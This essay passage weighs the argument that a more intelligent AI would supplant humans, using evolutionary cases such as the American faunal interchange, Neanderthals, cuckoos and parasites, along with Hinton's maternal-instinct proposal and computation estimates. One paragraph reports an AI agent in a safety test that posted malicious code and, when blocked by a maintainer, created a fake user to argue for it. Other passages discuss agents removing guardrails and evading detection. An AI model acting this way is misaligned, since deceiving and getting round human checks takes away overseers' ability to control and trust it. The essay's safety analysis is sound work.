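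The imbalance he describes is real. *In the Wake of Invasion* reports that more than half of the mammal genera now in South America descend from northern immigrants, while only 10% of North American genera have southern ancestry. Most of the rest of his account is wrong. Ground sloths had reached North America by about 9 million years ago, and relatives of the raccoon had reached South America by about 7 million years ago. The main movements began about 2.7 million years ago and, according to *The Great American Biotic Interchange revisited*, came in pulses when sea levels dropped. Many of the southern mammals that died out were not marsupials, and opossums, which are marsupials, still thrive in South America and have spread as far north as Canada.

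Some imbalance would have appeared even if northern and southern mammals had been equally capable. Suppose the north has 100 genera, the south has 50, and a tenth of each cross over. Ten northern genera then make up 17% of the southern total, while five southern genera make up 5% of the northern one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because southern mammals also died out faster. Juan Carrillo and colleagues analysed about 20,000 fossil finds in 2020 and found that immigrants from the two continents spread and formed new genera at similar rates. The imbalance came from extinctions among mammals native to southern South America.

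Biologists used to blame competition for these extinctions, and their best example was the sparassodonts, marsupial-like predators that included a sabre-toothed species. The fossils don't fit that explanation well. For most of the sparassodonts' decline, the only northern carnivores present were relatives of the raccoon, and the southern sabre-tooth seems to have vanished before the sabre-toothed cats arrived. *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American saber-tooth species* also found no support for competition as the cause. A cooler, drier climate is another possible cause, and *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* examines climate change as a trigger for the migrations themselves. Competition may have finished off some southern species, but nobody has shown that superior rivals, let alone more intelligent ones, caused the general decline.

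### What competitive exclusion requires

Behind Moravec's sentence is a real principle. Competitive exclusion means that two species with identical needs cannot live together indefinitely. The ecologist David Tilman gave it a precise form. Let *R* be the amount of the resource that limits both species, and suppose each grows at a rate of

*aR* − *m*

where *a* measures how well it uses the resource and *m* is its death rate. A species holds steady when *R* = *m*/*a*. Give both a death rate of 0.2 per day, and let *a* be 2 for the first species and 1 for the second. The first can survive on a resource level of 0.1, but the second needs 0.2. As the first multiplies, it drives the level down to 0.1, where the second shrinks by 0.1 per day and halves every week. It dies out however numerous it was at the start.

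When two species depend on the same limiting resource, the one that can live on less of it wins, and intelligence helps only if it lets a species live on less. Tilman grew two kinds of algae together, one that could live on less phosphate and one that could live on less silicate. At intermediate ratios of the two nutrients, each species was short of a different one, and they coexisted.

Gorillas and humans compete for land but hardly for food, since a mountain gorilla mostly eats plants such as wild celery and thistles. A farmer who clears a forest removes everything a gorilla needs without wanting any of it. Two species with very different needs can therefore still come into conflict if one of them remakes the place where both live.

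### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals come closer to meeting the condition. They hunted the same large animals as modern humans, in the same valleys. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' spread through Europe. Their brains were as large as ours. In 2014, the archaeologists Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed claims that Neanderthals' weapons, diet and symbolic objects showed they were inferior to modern humans, and found that the evidence did not support those claims.

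Neanderthals may have disappeared without modern humans being more capable. Krist Vaesen and colleagues calculated in 2019 that Neanderthal groups were so small that inbreeding and bad luck could have wiped them out even without a competitor. In 2017, Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman modelled two equally capable species, with small groups repeatedly migrating from Africa and none going the other way. Chance alone eventually leads to the residents' replacement in this model, because new migrants can arrive after earlier groups die out, but nobody replenishes the residents. Some early modern humans in Europe did die out, leaving no descendants there. This evidence does not rule out an advantage in language, trade or numbers, but the Neanderthals' disappearance does not prove that the more intelligent species won.

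The two populations also interbred. People whose ancestry lies outside Africa inherit about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Across some 7 billion people, that adds up to the DNA of 140 million Neanderthals, far more than were ever alive at one time. Judged by the survival of their genes, the Neanderthals partly succeeded, even though they no longer exist as a people.

### What humans and AI systems would both need

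AI systems need chips, electricity, cooling and land rather than food, mates or clean air. People also want most of what AI systems need, but the overlap is small at present. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. If their use doubled every three years, it would exceed the entire 2024 supply in about 18 years, though supply would also grow.

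The gorillas' experience suggests looking beyond present needs to possible competition for land and sunlight, since a field can grow wheat or hold solar panels. A person needs about 100 watts in the form of food, so all of humanity needs less than a terawatt, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the ground. That leaves enough for both people and machines unless the machines' demand keeps growing and nobody can limit it. Competitive exclusion therefore gives no reason to expect a clash soon, and the long-run outcome depends on the machines' goals and who controls them.

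### Clever individuals or clever societies

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues instead that people are unimpressive alone and dominate the planet because they learn from one another and pass on more than any individual could work out. Explorers with good brains and plenty of supplies have starved where local people lived well, because they didn't know which plants to eat or how to prepare them. When Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested two-year-old children against chimpanzees and orangutans in 2007, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees at problems of space and quantity, and far better at learning from others.

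On this account, larger groups are more likely to improve their techniques. If one person in a thousand improves on a technique in each generation, a band of 100 has about a 10% chance of an improvement, and a connected population of 10,000 is almost certain of one. In his Idle Words talk, Ceglowski similarly says that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to start making microchips again.

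MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) draws the opposite conclusion. Digital minds could copy themselves onto new hardware, pass on each new skill at once, and start from everything humans have written down. If shared knowledge is the source of human power, machines may be better placed to use it than any ape was. This is a good reply for written knowledge, but a civilisation also accumulates chip factories, mines and power stations, which a machine cannot copy from a library. It would need people to run them, at least at first. Henrich's account thus changes the second premise more than it refutes it. On his account, a single isolated machine, however intelligent, is less dangerous than the gorilla story implies, while a large, well-connected population of machines is more dangerous.

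### Cats, emus and endangered apes

Ceglowski also doubts that intelligence brings control. He says that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, and that Einstein would have had to use force. MIRI replies that a machine with an internet connection could hire someone to move the cat, and that people are easier to influence than cats because they act on words and can take a bribe. Obedience is also an odd measure of power, since owners decide where their cats live and whether they have kittens, even though the cats disobey them daily.

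His other example is the Australian army's 1932 campaign to shoot emus that were damaging farmers' wheat, recounted in RealClearHistory's *Australian Army Took on the Emu -- and Lost* (2023). The birds scattered, and soldiers with two machine guns fired nearly 10,000 rounds for fewer than 1,000 claimed kills. The government then turned to bounties, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 of them in six months of 1934. MIRI concludes more generally that repeated encounters favour the party that learns, as when people went from clubbing rats to trapping and poisoning them.

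Rats are still everywhere, though. A better Australian example for Ceglowski is the cane toad, which people brought from Hawaii in 1935 to eat beetles. RealClearHistory puts its population in the billions. Species that breed slowly and need one kind of habitat are easier for humans to wipe out than species that breed fast and eat almost anything.

This also answers the objection that intelligence cannot be worth much when so many intelligent animals are in trouble. The Independent reported in 2016 that every species of great ape was endangered or critically endangered, and the IUCN says that forest elephants are still declining in several key landscapes. Large-brained animals tend to have long childhoods and few offspring, which makes losses hard to replace, but humans caused most of those losses. Apes are the second most intelligent kind of animal, yet this has protected them less than fast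 breeding has protected rats, and humans also breed slowly.

### One dominant species

Gorillas, mammoths and wild mammals in general all lost ground to humans, so their declines count as a single case. Humans also differ from other apes in several ways, including their hands, their speech and their willingness to cooperate with strangers, so the record cannot show how much of their power came from intelligence alone. The American interchange is the one large case without humans, and it gives little support to the idea that the cleverer side wins.

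MIRI also draws on human history, where small differences in technology have given one group a decisive advantage over another. There are more of these cases, but the conquerors were not more intelligent than the people they conquered, and in the Americas disease did much of the killing. The cases show that better technology brings power, however a group acquires it. Intelligence well above the human level would bring power in the same way if it let machines invent and organise faster than people can respond. The second premise is plausible on that narrower reading, but a single dominant species is too little evidence to show how often the weaker party loses control, or whether it could keep control by shaping the stronger party in advance.

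## Does a less intelligent party ever control a more intelligent one?

The usual example of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, knows of hardly any others. "Evolution put a lot of work into allowing the baby to control the mother," he told BBC radio in December 2024, according to Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations to Stop Technology*. Nearly two years later, he told a Toronto audience that there were still few examples in nature, Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*.

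This question bears on the fourth premise of the successor argument, that the makers of a superintelligence could not reliably shape or restrain it. Hinton's list of examples leaves out the many simple organisms that exploit cleverer ones, though most of these cases are less comforting than his example of the baby.

### Hinton's proposal

At Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton argued that companies will not be able to keep AI submissive, because systems much smarter than people will find ways around the restrictions. He wanted researchers to build "maternal instincts" into AI instead, so that it would still care about people once it was more powerful than they are. Hinton was not sure how to do this technically, Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Hinton repeated the proposal in Toronto in spring 2026, calling it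 "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*.

Other researchers disagreed about what was new or useful in Hinton's proposal to give AI nurturing instincts. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described it as a simplified version of his own plan, in which engineers wire a system so that it can only pursue the objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails. LeCun's examples, listed in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, range from empathy and subservience to "Don't run people over". Emmett Shear, who runs an alignment start-up, told the Las Vegas conference that he would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI. Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, thought Hinton had framed the problem wrongly and called for AI that preserves human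 dignity and agency.

Some critics objected to the phrase itself. TechCentral.ie (2026) called the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. Qubit's *Az AI keresztapja szerint anyai ösztönökkel kellene ellátnunk az AI-t* (2025) reported a complaint from the magazine Futurism that mothers often need time to learn to bond with a baby. Both are fair criticisms of the wording, but they don't refute the proposal. In 1967 the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt found that virgin female rats and male rats began to look after pups after about a week of living with them. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to train a machine to care, because it suggests that animals can learn to do so without ever giving birth.

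### How a baby influences its mother

A baby begins to influence its mother before birth. Soon after implanting in the womb, the embryo releases the hormone that pregnancy tests detect. This hormone prevents the menstrual period that would otherwise expel the embryo. After birth, suckling makes the mother's brain release oxytocin, a hormone that starts the flow of milk and probably strengthens her attachment to the baby. The baby can also get her attention from across a room by crying. Marc Bornstein and colleagues observed 684 new mothers in 11 countries for a 2017 paper, and found that in every country they tended to respond to crying by picking the baby up or talking to it.

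Mothers respond in this way because women who did so in the past had more surviving children, who inherited the tendency. But selection does not favour giving a baby everything it cries for. The biologist Robert Trivers explained why in 1974. A mother is equally related to all her children, while a child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Suppose that more care gives this child a benefit *b* and costs the mother's other children *c*, both measured in surviving offspring. Selection acting on mothers favours the care if

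*b* > *c*

whereas selection acting on children favours demanding it if

*b* > *c*/2

Suppose another month of nursing adds 0.10 to *b* and 0.15 to *c*. The mother does better by weaning, since 0.10 is less than 0.15, but the child does better by demanding milk, since 0.10 is more than 0.075, half of 0.15. Trivers thought this explained why young mammals resist weaning.

David Haig, an evolutionary biologist, extended the idea to pregnancy in 1993. The placenta releases hormones that make the mother's body respond less to insulin, so sugar stays in her blood longer and more of it reaches the fetus. Her pancreas compensates by releasing more insulin. On Haig's account, the placenta's hormones and the mother's counteract each other, and she can develop diabetes if her pancreas doesn't release enough insulin.

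Mothers can also withdraw their care. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy told Early Childhood Matters (2025) that new mothers who sense they will have no support sometimes hold back, and in extreme cases give up altogether.

Even when all goes well, "control" overstates a baby's power over its mother, since it can decide when she wakes up but not which country it grows up in. Li's objection is strongest on this point. Hinton showed a slide in Toronto saying that a motherly AI would want humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential", which describes a well-kept dependant. In the terms of Russell's gorilla problem, Hinton's proposal gives up human supremacy and leaves human autonomy to the machine's discretion, though that would still be far better than extinction.

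### Parasites and cuckoos

*Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite with no brain, is the most famous case that Hinton omits. It reproduces sexually only in cats, so it benefits when a cat eats an infected rat. In 2000 Manuel Berdoy and colleagues let rats explore pens in which some corners smelled of cat. Healthy rats avoided those corners, but infected rats did not, and some seemed to prefer them.

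The evidence that the parasite Toxoplasma precisely controls its host is weaker than the popular story suggests. In 2020, Madlaina Boillat and colleagues found that infected mice became generally less anxious and more exploratory, with no special attraction to cats. The change was greater in mice with more parasites and more brain inflammation, which looks more like damage that happens to help the parasite than precise control. The evidence for effects on people is weaker still. In a 2016 study of 837 New Zealanders, Karen Sugden and colleagues found little sign that infection was linked to impulsiveness, mental illness or an unusual personality.

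A better-supported case is a tiny fluke whose larvae settle on the brains of Californian killifish and mature only in birds. Kevin Lafferty and Kimo Morris reported in 1996 that infected fish jerked, surfaced and flashed their bellies about four times as often as healthy ones. In pens open to the sky, birds were 10 to 30 times as likely to eat the infected fish.

A cuckoo chick manipulates its hosts from outside their bodies. It hatches in a smaller bird's nest, pushes out the eggs, and gets about as much food from a pair of reed warblers as four of their own chicks would. Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested why in experiments published in 1998. When they put a single blackbird or song thrush chick, about the size of a cuckoo, in a reed warbler's nest, the warblers brought it less food than a cuckoo would get, so size was not the reason. When the researchers played recordings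 of a cuckoo's begging calls beside the nest, the warblers fed the blackbird or thrush as much as they would a cuckoo. Recordings of a whole brood of reed warbler chicks had the same effect.

A single cuckoo chick calls so fast that it sounds like a full nest. Research has shown that reed warblers judge hunger by the area of open mouths they see as well as by the calls they hear, so the cuckoo's rapid calling compensates for having only one mouth to show.

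Genes are the limiting case, since a gene cannot think, yet inherited drives such as hunger and fear influence almost everything people do.

### Why the hold lasts

In all these cases, the less intelligent party can trigger a particular response in the more intelligent one without needing much intelligence itself. A cuckoo chick does not need to understand warblers, because natural selection has already eliminated the cuckoos whose calls failed.

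Selection also acts on the party being exploited, so a means of control lasts only if resisting it would do that party more harm than good. If cuckoos occupied 5 of every 100 warbler nests, warblers that abandoned any chick that sounded odd could save at most those 5 nesting attempts. If they also abandoned their own young by mistake in a tenth of the other 95 nests, they would lose 9.5 broods, so selection would favour warblers that raised every chick. Where mistakes are rarer or cuckoos more common, hosts do evolve defences. Naomi Langmore and colleagues reported in 2003 that superb fairy-wrens, an Australian host, abandon about 40% of the chicks of one cuckoo species.

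A commenter on *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* called house cats the closest example of a creature that has stably aligned a more intelligent one, largely by co-opting human maternal instinct. In 2009, Karen McComb and colleagues found some support for this. Cats that want food add a high note to their purr, at a pitch similar to a baby's cry, and even people who have never owned a cat find it more urgent than an ordinary purr. But this helps the cat get fed, while the owner still makes the larger decisions.

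LeCun points to the same spillover of parental care, noting that people protect and befriend helpless animals of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. Care can therefore extend beyond relatives, but it is unreliable, since a child may bottle-feed one lamb on a farm that sells the others for meat.

### Building a lever on purpose

Engineers have some advantages over cuckoos. They can read and change every parameter of a network, which is more access than any parasite has to a brain, and they can test a design thousands of times before releasing it. The machine also doesn't have to benefit from the arrangement. Maternal care evolved because it helped children survive, but a machine's care can be selected simply because the people choosing which version to keep like it.

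On the other hand, engineers understand only part of what a model's parameters do, and natural selection shaped maternal care in mammals over some 200 million years. When that care failed, a litter died but the species survived. Engineers can learn from failures in weak systems, but what they learn would have to hold in much stronger ones, where a single failure might be irreversible. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method for ensuring that a superintelligence would put human safety first.

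A few researchers have started studying small versions of the problem. Wyrick (*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, 2025) searched artificial networks for counterparts of mirror neurons, the brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. He reported circuits resembling empathy that supported cooperation. Balogh (*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, 2026) reversed Hinton's roles and had a "mother" network teach care to a "child" network.

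In Balogh's simulated world, people sometimes get thirsty, and the child network can either bring them water or earn a reward from its own task. Some of the water is poisoned, but the network can replace it. During training, the mother network blocks harmful choices, and the child network learns to grade each action from 0 to 1, with lower grades for actions that cause more harm or make it unavoidable later. If someone needs water within two steps and the water is poisoned, the child network gives returning to its own task a grade of only 0.2. Returning harms nobody immediately, but it would leave too little time to replace the water and deliver it.

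How the network uses these grades is crucial. Suppose it multiplied each action's reward by its grade. A harmless action with a reward of 3 and a grade of 1 would score 3, but a harmful one with a reward of 20 and a grade of 0.2 would score 4 and win. Under this rule, a large enough reward can always outweigh a low grade. Balogh therefore used a veto, which rules out any action graded below one half whenever a better one is available, however large the reward. With the veto and the learned grades protected, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes after the mother network was gone.

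Balogh obtained a real result about temptation, but in a very small setting. The definition of harm was fixed in advance, and the guarantees depend on giving the network an exact description of every situation, using only 27 categories. In the experiments, Balogh did not measure whether the child network was more capable than its teacher. There is also no general result in Balogh's work on whether a network that could remove the mechanism would choose to keep it.

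### Would a machine keep the lever?

Hinton thinks an AI able to rewrite its own code might refuse to delete its concern for people. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reported that he made this argument at a science festival in Tenerife that October. He compared the AI to a mother, who may long to sleep when her baby cries but would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer.

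The reasoning is sound but incomplete. An agent that judges changes by its current goals will normally reject one that would make it abandon them. This is another form of instrumental convergence, and here it works in humanity's favour. But the agent protects only what it cares about, and if a guardrail blocks its goals, it has a reason to remove the guardrail. Hinton's objection to enforced submission therefore applies to LeCun's guardrails too, unless the objectives behind them are right.

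A parent can also stop a baby's crying without helping the baby. In the nineteenth century many parents quietened babies with Mrs Winslow's Soothing Syrup, which contained morphine, and some of the babies died. A parent who wanted only silence would have considered the syrup a success. Hinton warned in Toronto that a chatbot trained on people's ratings can likewise learn to produce answers people like without pursuing the goals its makers intended. A machine that cared only about people's approval would have no reason to preserve any deeper concern for them, and it might find easier ways to get that approval.

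### Employers and experts

LeCun's more everyday counterexample is that most people "have no problem leading groups of people who are smarter than themselves", as quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*. For example, ministers direct scientists, and patients hire surgeons.

In what economists call a principal-agent relationship, a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent who often knows more. The principal does not need to match the agent's skill, because checking work can be much easier than doing it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. Employers can also tie pay to results, ask for a second opinion or fire people.

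These methods work imperfectly even between humans. A principal's control will be incomplete in practice, according to a standard American summary of agency law cited in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). The danger is greatest when the principal cannot easily observe or verify what the agent does. *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* (2021) simulated an employer who sees only results, and varied how much each side could remember about its surroundings. Good performance depended mainly on the employer's memory, and the agent's made little difference. This gives little support to the idea that a principal can safely be less intelligent than its agent.

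A simple calculation shows why the size of the gap matters. Suppose an accountant could steal 100 from her employer but would lose 900 in future earnings if caught. With a probability *p* of being caught, her expected gain is

100 × (1 − *p*) − 900 × *p* = 100 − 1,000*p*

If an employee's chance of being caught, *p*, is 0.3, she expects to lose 200 by stealing, so she stays honest even without a conscience. If she is good enough at hiding theft to lower *p* to 0.05, she expects to gain 50. The employer has the same powers as before, but they no longer deter her. Threats of dismissal or lost pay may deter a machine even less.

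Hinton speaks of a "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and cut emissions only during them. Independent engineers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road, which they could do because they were about as capable as the engineers who had cheated. AI systems have already tried to defeat human checks. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Toronto audience in November about a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable.

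Hinton compares supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an adult. Some monarchies have had a similar arrangement, with a child as king. Louis XIV became king of France at the age of four, and his mother and her ministers put down a revolt by nobles before he was old enough to govern. Edward V of England became king at twelve, but within three months his uncle and official protector, Richard, had taken the throne, and Edward then disappeared. Both boys depended on adults who could defeat other adults, and Edward lost his throne because his protector was disloyal. Hinton thinks people will also need loyal protectors, because only AIs that care about humans will be able to defend them from AIs that don't.

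## Does evolution show that intelligence far above ours is possible, and could arrive quickly?

The successor argument's first premise is that people can build a machine far more intelligent than themselves. The comparisons with gorillas and babies matter only if that is true. The usual evidence is that evolution produced the human brain without a plan, so engineers with a plan should be able to match it and then do better. Some writers add that human ancestors went from ordinary apes to the dominant species in a short time, and they expect machines to advance just as abruptly.

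### From brains to machines

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stated the argument from the brain in two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce it in machines before long.

Chalmers concluded that human-level machines will exist before long, by which he meant within centuries, unless something such as a war or a ban prevents it. He then specified in both premises that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who thinks that evolution needed divine help or extraordinary luck must therefore reject the first premise. The change makes the second premise easier to accept, because engineers can in principle copy a mechanical process.

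The argument supports only human-level AI, and Chalmers needed two more steps to reach superintelligence. The first is that people will create human-level AI by a method they can improve. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve that method to produce geniuses. Engineers can improve a machine that learns by giving it a better learning rule or more to learn from. The second step is Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one. This works only if gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent machines. In Chalmers's example of how it could fail, a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, so intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began, well short of superintelligence.

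Evolution is also better evidence that something is possible than that engineers will manage it soon, and confidence in engineers has to come from their own record. For example, a bacterium can turn sugar and salts into a copy of itself in about an hour, but no engineer has built a bacterium from raw chemicals.

Rationally Speaking (2009), a philosophy blog, complained that Chalmers had mixed up natural selection, artificial selection and simulated evolution in a talk on the subject. There are indeed two distinct arguments, which *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates. The first is that engineers could rerun evolution on a fast enough computer. The second is that intelligence cannot be extremely hard to produce if a blind search found it, so engineers will probably find some way to build it. Both assume that the evolution of human intelligence was not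 a fluke.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

That assumption is harder to defend than it looks. Whether intelligence evolves on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved. Similarly, someone who interviews only lottery winners can't learn the odds of winning from the fact that they all won. So a person who thought the two possibilities equally likely should still think so after learning that humans evolved. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

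Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers, which gives the result above on the usual ways of counting observers. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also favour theories on which more observers exist. Suppose that a fair coin toss creates 10 people if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails. Someone who knows only that she is one of those people should then think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Applied to planets, this reasoning supports the easy evolution of intelligence so strongly that almost no biological evidence could outweigh it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to settling a factual question this way, so they also look for evidence that would count under the self-sampling assumption alone.

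### Octopuses, crows and locks

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved among the ancestors of whoever is asking, but not that anything similar evolved elsewhere on the same planet. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The crow line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

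Suppose such abilities have a 0.9 probability of appearing in a second line of descent if they are easy to evolve, and a 0.01 probability if they are hard. Finding them in octopuses then raises the odds that they are easy rather than hard to evolve by a factor of 90. The numbers are invented, but this reasoning is why biologists' discoveries about clever birds are relevant to AI.

The evidence does not show that every step toward human intelligence was likely. Octopuses, crows and humans all inherited neurons from the same distant ancestor, so the origin of neurons could still have been a fluke. There may also have been a very improbable step between a crow's abilities and a person's, since no other living species has reached the human level. Their absence is only weak evidence of such a step, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from evolving to it. And an octopus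 brain may work in a way that cannot be scaled up to human intelligence, just as a chess program cannot be scaled up to do a lawyer's job.

The timing of evolution helps with the second gap. Hanson imagined people who have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, when we hear only from those who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take far longer than an hour. Among the successes, however, all the hard locks take about equally long on average, and about the same amount of time remains at the end. If there are *n* hard locks, the chance that a successful person finishes within a fraction *f* of the hour is roughly

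*f*^*n*

The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, so about 80% of the time in which Earth can support life has passed. If human intelligence required seven very improbable steps, the chance of completing them this early would be 0.8^7, or about 21%. If it required 100, the chance would be about two in ten billion. If the model is right, there could have been a handful of such steps, but not hundreds. The steps should also be spread across the history of life. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

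Brandon Carter, the physicist who first used this model, thought the same history showed that intelligence is rare. He saw no reason why evolution should normally take about as long as a star lasts to produce intelligence, so he thought it probably takes far longer and that Earth was lucky. Even if he is right, AI may not be much harder to build. If the luck was needed to form the first cells, engineers can do without it, because computers don't need cells.

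### The evolution anchor

Rerunning evolution on a computer is a separate proposal, and people have tried to estimate how much computation it would take. The best-known estimate is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The report compares six ways of estimating the computation needed to train an AI system that could transform the economy. The "evolution anchor" gives the highest estimate. It assumes that engineers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection, and adds up the computation done by every animal brain since the first neurons.

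Cotra estimated that about 10^21 animals were alive at a typical moment. Most were tiny, so she gave each the abilities of a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 operations per second. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds, or some 600 million years. Multiplying these gives

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations

Using worms for this makes some sense because, by her figures, they perform about 10^25 operations per second, slightly more than all the human brains alive today (about 7 × 10^24). For most of history there were also no humans.

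According to the research group Epoch AI, Cotra's framework treats computation as the key bottleneck to AI progress. Epoch AI has also estimated the computation used to train several well-known models, and the table compares some of these estimates with the biological figures.

| What the computation covers | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | about 10^23 |
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | about 10^24 |
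| Training GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 |
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | about 10^41 |

The evolution anchor is about 200 trillion times the estimated computation used to train Grok 4. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts recent growth in training computation at 3.6-fold a year, a rate that would close the gap in about 26 years. Nobody could pay for 26 years of such growth unless computation became vastly cheaper.

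Even the size of the gap is uncertain. In a similar calculation in 2012, Shulman and Bostrom found that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron must be. They also thought that engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but they could not say whether this would reduce the total by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

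Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argued that Cotra's estimate could instead be too low, because a simulation would also need an environment for the animals to live in, which could multiply the computation required many times over. Shulman and Bostrom had anticipated this, and thought an artificial world designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft by Ahuja and Schmidt, started from the energy that Earth receives from the Sun. They converted it into computation at the efficiency of a human body or brain, and got upper limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40. These are close to Cotra's figure, but they don't answer Sempere's objection, because they cover only the computation done by animals, not the computation needed to simulate their environment.

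Cotra doubted that evolution was the right comparison and gave more weight to methods based on brain size. Her overall forecast centred on the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten now considers too late. She had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was nearer 200%.

Developers have built very capable systems with a tiny fraction of 10^41 operations, so engineers evidently do not need to repeat evolution's search. But language models learn from text written by people whose brains evolution had already shaped and who had knowledge collected by earlier generations. The models' success therefore shows how much computation it takes to learn from humans, not how much it takes to produce intelligence where none existed.

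### Three million years

Lucy's species, an upright ape that lived in East Africa about three million years ago, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres, roughly a third the size of a modern human's. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky used this history to argue that intelligence might increase very quickly once AI reaches a certain level. He reasoned that natural selection had worked on these brains at a roughly steady rate, so progress should have slowed sharply if each improvement had been much harder to find than the last. Instead, a modest change in the brain took our ancestors from stone tools to spacecraft. Some AI researchers expect machines to make a similar leap, which they call a "sharp left turn", and expect that safety measures will not keep up.

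Three million years is fast only by evolutionary standards. It contains about 120,000 human generations, so the brain grew by less than a thousandth of one percent per generation on average. Human power grew much later. People have had brains of modern size for some 300,000 years, but they began farming only about 12,000 years ago, and their numbers have since risen from a few million to over 8 billion. Bigger brains cannot explain that rise, because brains did not grow during it. The accumulated culture that Henrich emphasises is a better explanation.

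The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, less exceptional than people had assumed. She dissolved brains into an even soup and counted the cell nuclei in samples of it. In 2009, her team reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly what one would expect of a primate brain that size. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains do, so by her calculation a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 35 kilograms. Primates can pack in more neurons without enlarging them.

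This is evidence against the idea that a late change in the brain's design suddenly made humans intelligent. It also gives some reason to doubt that AI will progress slowly, since it suggests that scaling up an existing design was enough, and AI companies have taken much the same approach for years. But the total number of neurons doesn't fully explain intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement.

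More neurons also need more food. Herculano-Houzel estimated that a brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, so a human brain uses around 500, a fifth or more of what many people eat. In 2012 she and Karina Fonseca-Azevedo calculated that an ape living on raw food would not have enough hours in the day to feed both a gorilla's body and a human's brain. They suggested that cooking removed this limit, because cooked food yields more energy. Every enlargement of the brain had to make up for its energy use immediately through extra food or surviving children, which is one reason the process took so long.

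Engineers do not work under that limit. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as about 5 million brains. Engineers are limited by money, chips and electricity, which they can expand within years.

Evolution is usually gradual, and Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* expects the same of AI. Large animals and plants did not appear as soon as there was enough oxygen for them, because they also needed ways for cells to stick together, communicate and switch genes on and off, and these arose bit by bit. Similarly, the article expects that AI will probably spread through existing companies and institutions before anything like a civilisation of robots appears. That is reasonable, but gradual change can still be fast. The human brain also grew bit by bit, and other species had no time to adapt to what followed. If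 each new AI model is only a little better than the last but a new one arrives every two months, governments may still have little time to respond.

### Squirrels, ladders and ceilings

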